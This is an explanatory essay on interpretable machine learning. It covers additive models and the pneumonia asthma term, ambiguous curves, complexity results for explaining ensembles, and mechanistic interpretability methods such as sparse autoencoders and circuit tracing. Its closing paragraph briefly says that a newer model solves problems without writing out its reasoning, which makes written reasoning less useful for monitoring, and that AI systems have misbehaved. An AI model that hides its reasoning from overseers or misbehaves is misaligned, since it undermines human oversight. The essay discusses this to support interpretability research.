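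Recent comparisons also suggest that additive models lose little performance on tabular data, which has one column per input variable. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real data and concluded that the loss is modest in many applications. Additive models did particularly well on smaller datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, explainable boosting machines ranked first among nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, but their lead over a method that searches for short formulas was not statistically significant.

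In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared about 30 methods, including opaque models, on 300 datasets, and their additive model with pair terms ranked in the top third. They also built 40 harder tests by removing a whole region of the inputs from the training data and testing the models there. On these tests, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method based on large numbers of decision trees. But their model starts with a term for every pair of inputs and combines curves at several levels of detail. The results show that additive models can be accurate, but they don't show that a model small enough to read would do as well.

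### The asthma term

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that made them appear to be at low risk.

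The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care, in which case a network could have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but they could see it and change it.

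Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients, and trained their additive model on it. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They explain that an expert can repair the model, without changing its other terms, by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk.

The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or intensive care is again the reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rules from the 1990s gave no warning about chest pain because the rule-based method had not learned a rule about it. A readable model is therefore an unreliable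 guide to what an opaque model has learned from the same data.

Repairing a term is also harder than finding it. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, but Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. These patients usually received intensive care, so the records can't show how much higher the risk is, and a doctor would have to choose the number. If the researchers removed asthma from the inputs and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease might absorb part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an input can change the graphs of other inputs correlated with it. They don't report a trial of a repaired model on patients.

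Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what people use the model for. In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they usually get, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how they would fare without that care. The curves provide only what the insurer needs, because they describe associations in the records rather than the effects of an intervention.

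A graph does not show whether its curve is also a causal effect. The researchers noticed the asthma term because it contradicted medical knowledge. If intensive care had only made a dangerous condition look mildly dangerous, the curve would have sloped in the expected direction and they might well have missed it.

### Different curves, same predictions

Correlated inputs can make even the associations ambiguous. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income twice, once from a payslip (x₁) and once from a tax return (x₂), and the two always agree. These three models then give every applicant the same score:

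- score = 2x₁
- score = x₁ + x₂
- score = 5x₁ − 3x₂

The third model appears to penalize people for the income on their tax return. Its weights correctly describe its calculation, but the lender's data give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

Curves have the same problem, and the inputs don't need to be identical. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, set out the general case. If some curve h₁(x₁) is nearly equal to a curve h₂(x₂) throughout the data, then for any number d,

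f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + d·h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − d·h₂(x₂)]

The right-hand side is another additive model with different curves and almost the same predictions. Statisticians call this kind of dependence concurvity. More flexible curves make it worse because they give more ways to approximate one input from another.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial data, where they knew the true formula:

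Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

They made X₅ almost equal to the square of another input, X₃, which doesn't appear in the formula. A model trained on X₁, X₅ and X₆ had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ gave an error of 0.539. The results varied by about 0.01 between runs, and the noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5. An analyst comparing the two models would have little reason to reject the second, even though it includes a curve for X₃, which has no direct effect.

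In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) propose penalizing a model during training if its curves are correlated. This discourages large contributions that cancel out, like the 5 and the −3 in the lender's third model, and in their experiments it reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues object that if two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. They would rather give experts several models that are about equally accurate. This seems more honest when people want to learn about the world, but a lender still has to choose one model to use.

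*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a larger sample may separate inputs that are dependent only in a particular sample, but not inputs that are dependent in the whole population. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training algorithms can produce additive models that are equally accurate but have contradictory curves. They also warn against models that rely on very few inputs, because these can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups.

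### Curves that change with new data

Insurers retrain their pricing models regularly, so an explanation that was correct last year may no longer apply. To measure how much the curves change, Côté and Côté trained models on part of the data, added new records, trained them again and calculated the average squared distance between the old and new curves. They used three sets of car-insurance records, each with at least 100,000 policyholders.

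On the dataset analysed most closely, generalized linear models, which fit straight lines, changed least between the two versions. Additive models with smooth curves changed most, and explainable boosting machines fell in between. In the additive model of claim frequency, most of the change came from the curve for vehicle age, particularly for very old cars, which were rare in the data. The boosting machine also changed because many of its most unstable pairwise terms appeared in only one of the two versions.

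Large changes in the curves didn't always lead to large changes in the predictions, because changes in different curves can cancel out. An insurer that monitors only its prices could therefore miss a change in the reasons it would give for them.

Côté and Côté also tried starting the new model from the old model's predictions, so that it only had to learn the corrections. This roughly halved how much the boosting machine's curves moved in eight of nine tests, and in most cases prediction error changed by less than 1%. The explanations become more consistent from year to year, but not necessarily more correct. If the first model contained a misleading term like the one for asthma, this method could help preserve it.

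## Whether understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole

The lender could argue that anyone who knows the scorecard's lines and the rule that joins them understands the model, because every line has a plain meaning and the rule is to add the lines up and compare the total with the cut-off.

The lines and the rule contain all the information needed to determine every decision. A person who has them may still have to work out what follows from them, and the weights can be a poor guide to the results.

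### What the cut-off does to the weights

The weights 2, 1 and 1 suggest that income counts double. Here is what happens if the lender changes nothing except the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Combinations that get a loan | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | anyone who meets at least one condition |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | anyone with the income, and anyone who meets both other conditions |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | people with the income who meet at least one other condition |
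| 4 | 1 of 8 | people who meet all three conditions |

At a cut-off of 3, nobody gets a loan without the income. At a cut-off of 2, the income is enough by itself, but an applicant can also get a loan without it. At a cut-off of 1 or 4, the income matters exactly as much as a long stay at one address, even though it earns twice the points.

Income doesn't need a large weight to be indispensable, either. Suppose the three lines are worth 100, 99 and 99 points and the cut-off is 199. The two lesser lines add up to 198, one point short, so this lender makes the same eight decisions as the one with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a cut-off of 3. Yet most people reading these weights would conclude that the three facts matter about equally.

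A line can even have a clear meaning and no effect at all. Suppose the lender doubles its points to 4, 2 and 2, doubles the cut-off to 6, and adds 1 point for having a phone contract. The extra point would change the decision only for someone with exactly 5 points from the other lines, but those can only add up to 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. "A phone contract counts in your favour" is a correct reading of the line, even though having one never helps anyone get a loan.

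The lender might reply that a reader who makes these mistakes hasn't understood the joining rule. But if understanding the rule includes knowing what it does to these lines, the argument is valid only because its premise contains its conclusion.

### Humphreys and Creel

Philosophers of science have had the same dispute about computer simulations. In a 2004 book that Creel quotes, Paul Humphreys held that a complex model is transparent when a person can break it down into steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with others". He thought a computation would be transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step.

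Creel answers that size is an obstacle but speed is not, since anyone can read the log of a finished calculation at leisure. Checking some computer-aided proofs line by line would take longer than a human lifetime, and a person who did finish might still not know how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. Programmers already write most code in separate functions with defined inputs and outputs, so if decomposition were enough, very few programs would be opaque.

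Whether the objection applies to Humphreys depends on the meaning of "in combination with others". If the steps only have to be legitimate to join together, the scorecard with the phone line meets the requirement, and its readers can still be wrong about it. If a person has to know what the steps do jointly, the objection fails, but Humphreys is no longer claiming that decomposition produces understanding. Humphreys recognized that some processes have no simpler description than the joint action of their many parts. Where the opacity can't be removed, the 2004 book recommends giving up the demand for transparency and improving the model by trial and error.

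Creel prefers partial transparency to none, and distinguishes three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the whole system carries out. For the lender, this is the rule that an applicant must have the required income and meet at least one other condition. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, here with points and a cut-off. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. If a faulty data feed sends incomes in thousands, so that 42,000 arrives as 42, the lender will reject everyone that day, and nobody will be able to find the cause by examining only the rule and the code.

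According to Creel, none of the three kinds of transparency guarantees another. Different programs can carry out the same algorithm, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how a given program works. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what two standard cosmology packages were supposed to compute, but when they ran the same model through both, they found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Someone can also have the other two kinds of transparency and lack run transparency. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope carried by a balloon, and the resulting errors are hard to find by studying correct code.

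The climate case concerns functional transparency. Climate models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. To make them work together, programmers add local fixes, or kludges, that have no basis in theory. These kludges may change what a model computes even though it still looks as if it follows a tidy algorithm. Creel takes this case from Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who call a model transparent when scientists can say how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. They think this is impossible for some climate models. Creel objects that even this knowledge would not be enough. A well-known model from 1978 predicts that the governing party will win re-election if the economy is strong. Political scientists know which component makes the prediction succeed, but the component doesn't explain why voters behave this way.

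With a neural network, the parts are simple and the joins are known exactly. Given the weights and an image, a person could in principle compute the response of every artificial neuron and arrive at the network's answer. Creel points out that this person still wouldn't know why the network classifies images correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. (Whether neurons are the right parts to look at is a separate question.)

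These cases refute the idea that tracing the steps reveals the algorithm. They give less support to Creel's stronger claim that structural transparency never requires functional transparency. Creel's definition of structural transparency requires a person to understand how the code brings about the program's result, not just to be able to read the code. It is hard to see how anyone could know how a program realizes an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. The network's observer has a complete trace, which falls short of structural transparency under this definition.

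### How much work is left

Computer scientists can assess how hard it is to work out the rest from the parts and the rule when a computer, rather than a person, does the work. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. For a given question, they call one type more "c-interpretable" than another if answering the question for the first type belongs to a strictly easier class of problems.

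Two kinds of answer are central to this research. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Low income is a sufficient reason for rejecting the applicant who earns 25,000, and the missed payments and recent move together are a sufficient reason for rejecting the one who earns 60,000. A minimal change is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. That number is one for each of these applicants and two for someone who scores no points. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls such answers condition-like, in contrast to scores that rank inputs by importance.

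For a single linear model, a computer can find both quickly, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It ranks the facts by how much each one supports the decision and works down the list. For an applicant with all 4 points, income ranks first, and income plus one more fact guarantees the loan.

Other problems are NP-hard, meaning that a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many packing and scheduling puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and that in the worst case the work grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem.

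Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, used this framework to test what happens when simple models are joined. An ensemble is a group of models that decide by vote, so the joining rule is about as simple as a rule can be. Their results for trees and linear models were:

| Question about one decision | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
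|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee it? | fast | hard | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | fast | hard | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | harder | fast | harder |
| In how many combinations of the other facts does it stay the same? | fast | hard | hard | hard |

"Hard" covers NP-complete problems, problems where a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", is quick to check, and the corresponding counting problems. "Harder" means that a problem would probably be slow to solve even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

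The ensembles stay hard to explain even when every member has a small fixed size. This is strong evidence against the lender's argument. A person could read each member at a glance and know the voting rule, but a computer with the same information might have no practical way to find which facts guaranteed a decision. Combining neural networks makes no difference, because several networks and a vote can be rewritten as one larger network.

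### Two scorecards and a vote

Two linear models can be hard to analyze together even when each is easy to analyze alone. For example, the rules "at least 100 points" and "at most 100 points" are both trivial, but an applicant who has to satisfy both needs exactly 100, and it can be hard to work out from the point values whether anyone can score that.

The proof by Bassan and colleagues reverses this idea. For example, a lender might give 14, 23, 37, 41 and 58 points for five facts about an applicant. One rule votes to approve everyone who scores below 100, another votes to approve everyone who scores above 100, and a tie counts as approval. Every applicant then gets one vote and a loan, except an applicant with exactly 100 points, who gets no votes and is refused.

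Neither rule shows whether this lender ever rejects anyone. Checking all 32 combinations shows that none adds up to exactly 100, so everyone gets a loan. The closest totals are 99 (41 + 58) and 101 (23 + 37 + 41). If both rules used 99 instead of 100, the lender would reject only applicants who have the last two facts and no others.

The subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, is to find out whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. In the proof, an applicant with none of the facts gets a loan, and the question is whether the approval would hold whatever the facts were. It would hold only if no selection of the numbers adds up to the target, so a quick way to check sufficient reasons would also solve subset sum. Requiring the selection to have a particular size extends the result to minimal changes. Bassan and colleagues write in their introduction that two linear models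 are enough for every question they study, but their proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five.

Models with few trees are easier to analyze. A computer can pick one leaf from each tree, check whether a case could reach all of them at once, and repeat this for every selection. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million selections, which is manageable, but a hundred trees with three leaves each give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For any fixed number of trees, all the questions in the table are therefore fast to answer except the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. Bassan and colleagues advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

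Even a single linear model can be hard to understand as a whole. Finding out whether the phone contract ever matters means finding out whether the other lines can add up to exactly 5, which is the subset sum problem again. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that questions of this kind about a linear model are hard in general, although finding a sufficient reason for one of its decisions is fast. For trees, finding the smallest set of inputs that settles every case is fast, but finding the smallest set of facts that settles one case is hard. The difference arises because a model has only one minimal set of inputs that settles all cases, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons.

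### What hardness does not measure

These are worst cases, and the proof for two linear models depends on very long numbers. If a lender has 60 lines worth at most 100 points each, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations of facts but only 6,001 possible totals. A computer can add the lines one at a time, keep a list of the totals it can reach, and check almost immediately whether 100 is among them. Barceló and colleagues prove a similar result for counting combinations in a single linear model with small whole-number weights. Real scorecards use small numbers, so the theorem has little bearing on a lender with two of them. Small numbers help less in a large ensemble, where Bassan and colleagues show that counting stays hard.

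The ranking of models also depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models than for trees, but counting is easier for trees. A person may not need the smallest sufficient reason, however. The answers along one path through a tree are already a sufficient reason for the decision at its end, though perhaps not the smallest, and a loan officer can read them out.

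More importantly, these results concern how hard a question is for a computer, which can differ from how hard it is for a person. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. A computer can quickly count outcomes in a tree with a million leaves that no person could take in, and a person with a pencil can settle the case of the five facts in a few minutes. The advice to use fewer, deeper trees may even make each tree harder for a person to read.

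Still, if every known method takes exponential time on some models, a person who has read all the parts of such a model has no reliable shortcut either. Hardness is therefore evidence against the claim that knowing the parts is always enough to understand the whole, but it doesn't show that people fail to understand any particular model.

### When addition joins the parts

The lender's argument is most likely to hold for additive models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that, given the highest and lowest points of every curve, a computer can calculate how far each input could move the score. It can then rank the inputs and find a smallest sufficient reason as it would for a linear model. This is fast if the curves are smooth splines or if each input has only a few possible values. If the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the inputs are continuous,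 finding the highest point of even one curve can be hard. The difficulty then lies inside a part, and dividing inputs such as income into a few bands can remove it.

The cut-off complicates even this case. The Shapley value is one way to divide credit for an output. Suppose all eight combinations in the original scorecard are equally common, and an applicant meets all three conditions. An analyst reveals her facts one at a time and notes how each changes the expected result. The Shapley value of income is the average change from revealing her income, taken over all six possible orders.

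Income gets exactly twice as much credit as each of the other facts for the score, but 5.5 times as much for the decision at a cut-off of 3. At that cut-off, the chance of approval starts at 3/8. Income raises it to 3/4 if it is considered first, and from 1/2 to 1 if it is considered second or third, so its average contribution is 11/24. The other facts contribute 2/24 each. At a cut-off of 2, income gets 2.5 times as much credit as each of the others, and at 1 or 4 all three facts get equal credit. Bassan and colleagues prove that for additive models with smooth curves, Shapley values are fast to compute for the score but hard to compute for the decision.

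Terms that combine several inputs bring back further difficulties. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with two terms that share an input, x₂:

| | Value of one term | Value of the other term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so changing x₂ cannot reverse the decision. Someone who examined the terms separately would find that each can fall to −2 and might worry that the total could fall to −4. But both terms can't be −2 together, because x₂ would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

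Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason in an additive neural network can be as hard as in an unrestricted one, even if every term has at most some fixed number of inputs. They don't establish that two inputs per term are enough. The problem becomes manageable if the terms link the inputs into small separate groups, because a computer can then treat each group as one part. The pneumonia model's ten pairwise terms, for instance, could link at most 11 of its 46 inputs into a single group.

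In tests on nine datasets, limiting the groups in this way lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with including every pair. On a German credit dataset, the new method found sufficient reasons that used 31% of the inputs on average and took under four minutes. The better of two standard methods needed 55% of the inputs and 27 minutes. The guarantee covers only small changes in the remaining inputs, but the results suggest that a developer can often choose parts that are easier to reason about together without losing much accuracy.

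### From the whole to the parts

Understanding the whole also doesn't guarantee understanding the parts. Someone who knows that the lender requires the income condition and at least one other can predict every decision without knowing whether the weights are 2, 1 and 1 or 100, 99 and 99.

The difference has no effect until a lender changes its rule. If the lender with the smaller weights lowers its cut-off from 3 to 2, it approves everyone with the required income. If the lender with the larger weights lowers its cut-off from 199 to 198, it approves anyone who meets any two conditions, but income alone is still not enough. Before these changes, both lenders made the same decision about every applicant, so their past decisions could not have shown that they would differ afterwards.

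Creel describes a similar gap in image recognition. Google researchers generated pictures to show what a neural network associated with the word "dumbbell", and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. They had learned something about what the whole network did, but not which group of neurons to change. Creel notes that researchers in this situation usually retrain the network, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own.

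## What counts as a part of a neural network

A neural network doesn't come with a written list of parts, as the lender's scorecard does, so anyone who wants to understand its components first has to decide what they are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have tried neurons, directions in the network's activity, and circuits built from either. They still disagree about which parts to use, and two leading teams no longer mainly aim to divide whole networks into parts.

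### Why single weights mean so little

GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. Changing just one of them usually makes no noticeable difference to the text the model produces.

The weights are numerous, and the size of any one of them means nothing apart from the others. In the small network with three hidden nodes that a person can work through with a calculator, someone could multiply all the weights leading into one hidden node by 10 and divide the weight leading out of it by 10, and every applicant would get the same score. A weight of 0.3 could just as well be 3. Weights in a linear model also depend on units, but the reader knows those units, whereas nobody chose a unit for the output of a hidden node.

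Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to avoid this problem by splitting a network's parameters into subcomponents that each involve many weights, and tracing how these interact on particular inputs. Most research has instead studied the network's activity.

### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers call the hidden nodes neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, few enough to study one at a time. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image models suggested single neurons might represent things like the colour red or a vertical edge.

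Other neurons made no sense under this method. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons was superposition. On this view, a network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each pattern with a combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activity. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the patterns interfere only a little.

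A small invented example shows how this could make neurons unreadable. Two neurons respond to three kinds of text:

| Text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | 0 |
| Computer code | 0 | 5 |
| Recipes | 3 | 4 |

Each neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of text, so neither has a simple meaning. But each kind of text has its own direction: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for code and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. These three directions are learned features, and a person who knew them could tell from the two activations which kind of text the model was processing.

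### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them, using recordings of the first network's activity. It begins by computing a strength for each learned feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Here a is the list of activations, wᵢ is a list of weights, and bᵢ is a constant that can keep the strength at zero until the activations are large enough. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up directions, each multiplied by its strength:

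â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the recordings:

loss = Σⱼ (aⱼ − âⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first sum penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes large strengths. In practice, the second pushes most strengths to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The directions all have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

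Writing x and y for the two neurons, these settings separate the three kinds of text:

| Learned feature | Strength | French (5, 0) | Code (0, 5) | Recipes (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | max(0, x − 3y/4) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | max(0, y − 4x/3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Recipes | max(0, 2.5x + 2.5y − 12.5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For a recipe, the copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. An autoencoder with no recipe direction could make an equally exact copy by treating the recipe as 3 units of French and 4 of code. Only the penalty favours using the recipe direction, which seems right to us. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the recipe direction and 0.7 for the mixture. So the method assumes that a network uses few learned features at a time, and it would still give a sparse description of a network that did not.

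The penalty also distorts the copy. Lowering the recipe strength from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training produces a copy that is slightly too weak. With the settings in the table, a fainter recipe with activations (1.5, 2) gets a strength of zero on all three lines and is missing from the copy.

Training doesn't label the directions it finds, so a person or a language model has to read the texts that activate each one and guess what it stands for. There may be a great many directions to label. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what neurons contribute to later layers instead of copying the activity it reads. The transcoder has 49,152 learned features for each layer of GPT-2 Small, 16 times the number of neurons in the layer, and 589,824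 in total.

The copies have also been poor by one demanding standard. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at a single layer of a language model with the autoencoder's copy usually makes the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several such replacements, which could make the predictions even worse. Whatever the copy leaves out is part of how the model works, but a list of learned features doesn't describe it.

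### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known examples, the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The parts in this study were attention heads, rather than neurons or learned features. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and GPT-2 Small has 144 of them.

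They set out to explain the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. They replaced the activity of one head at a time with its activity from a run on a different sentence, and measured how much the gap changed. This identified a few heads near the output that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. They repeated the procedure to find which heads influence those, and worked backwards to the start of the model. In the resulting circuit, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer the copying heads away from "John", and the copying heads then pick the remaining name.

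To test the circuit, they kept its 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences in which no name is repeated. The gap fell only to about 3.1, so the circuit accounts for 87% of the original gap. This is equivalent to the model's odds falling from about 35:1 to about 22:1.

Reaching 87% with 18% of the heads is a good result, but it is one measure on one kind of sentence, so it doesn't mean that anyone understands 87% of GPT-2 Small. The experiment also revealed a general problem with interventions. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main copying heads, other heads that had done little before took over some of the copying. An experimenter who only switched off the main heads and watched the output would therefore underestimate what those heads normally do.

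Interventions are still necessary, because a part can respond to a concept without influencing the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two learned features in a Claude model that respond to the word "green" in programming contexts and favor green-related words in the output. Both are active when someone asks the model for the color of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second does not change the answer. The second feature connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colors, and suppressing it did change the answer when someone asked the model for the code for green.

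The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking learned features and asked another Claude model to guess which feature in each group would alter the model's behaviour. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. When the guesser saw only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, which are the usual basis for naming it, the score was 0.457. Adding information about the words each feature favours and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. There were only ten groups, chosen to be confusing, but the result is a reason not to trust names that nobody has tested by intervening on the features.

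### Which division is the right one?

Training a larger sparse autoencoder on the same network often splits one learned feature into several. In the example with two neurons, recipes might divide into cakes and soups. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Williams and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose between the coarse and fine divisions. Many researchers treat feature splitting as a defect in the method because they assume that the network has one true set of parts that a better method would reveal. A review quoted by Williams and colleagues describes this goal as "carving neural networks at their joints".

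Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. They compare it with biology, where one scientist studies an organ, another the cells in it and a third the molecules in the cells. Each describes a real mechanism, and the lower levels are no more real than the higher ones. Which level matters depends on the scientist's purpose. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a division of a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene for a given purpose. Someone who wants to detect deception may need to divide a model differently from someone who wants to know how it will handle unfamiliar inputs.

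If suppressing a supposed "green" feature leaves every answer about green unchanged, the feature is a bad part to use for controlling those answers, whatever level it belongs to. Different kinds of things can still count as parts, just as there can be recipes for both cakes and soups.

Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. An intervention can show that a direction affects what a model writes about cats without showing whether the direction represents cats or cat-shaped things. The two interpretations predict the same response to ordinary photographs but may predict different responses to a cat-shaped cushion.

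### Explanations that fit too easily

Descriptions of a network at different levels can all be true. Incompatible explanations that fit the same network equally well are more troubling, as is a method that produces a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain.

Two different circuits in the same network can each reproduce all of its decisions. Suppose two hidden nodes each output 1 for an applicant with a good income and 0 for anyone else, and the lender approves a loan if the outputs add up to at least 1. If an analyst keeps either node and sets the other to zero, every decision stays the same. Both circuits therefore score 100% on the test that gave 87% for GPT-2 Small, even though they have no hidden node in common.

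In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for competing explanations of the same network, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations that fitted the same circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched the network's internal activity. The ambiguity in this setting did not come from too little data, because they could check every candidate.

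Another paper by Méloux and colleagues, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), reports that common methods, including sparse autoencoders and some tests based on interventions, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

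Even random weights preserve some information about the input, so a direction in an untrained network may really respond to French text. It would be a mistake to conclude that training put the direction there or that the network uses it for anything. This matters particularly when naming learned features, because trained and untrained networks might both yield a tidy list of texts about one subject.

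Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state the alternative explanations, test whether the data favour the preferred one, and report the remaining uncertainty. In the simplest case, someone who finds a circuit in a trained network could run the same search on an untrained copy and see whether the result scores nearly as well. This would catch many false discoveries. It wouldn't help a researcher choose between the lender's two hidden nodes, though, because the evidence for each is equal, and an honest report would say that either node is enough.

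### Two teams change their aims

For several years, much of this research aimed to take a whole network apart. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from this goal. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and check their progress on concrete tasks.

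One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and judged each new design by how accurately it reconstructed the network's activations at a given level of sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant unless it was zero. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable learned features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

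Nanda and colleagues say that the useful results so far came from very incomplete knowledge of models, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, though they don't rule out that it could work with more time. One reader commenting on the post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict the uses of a theory they had not yet invented. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay, defends the older goal on more practical grounds. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match their networks more faithfully.

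Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had pursued full decomposition longer than most. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" in its priorities over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people now learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants to monitor internal activity. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need to be investigated to find the causes.

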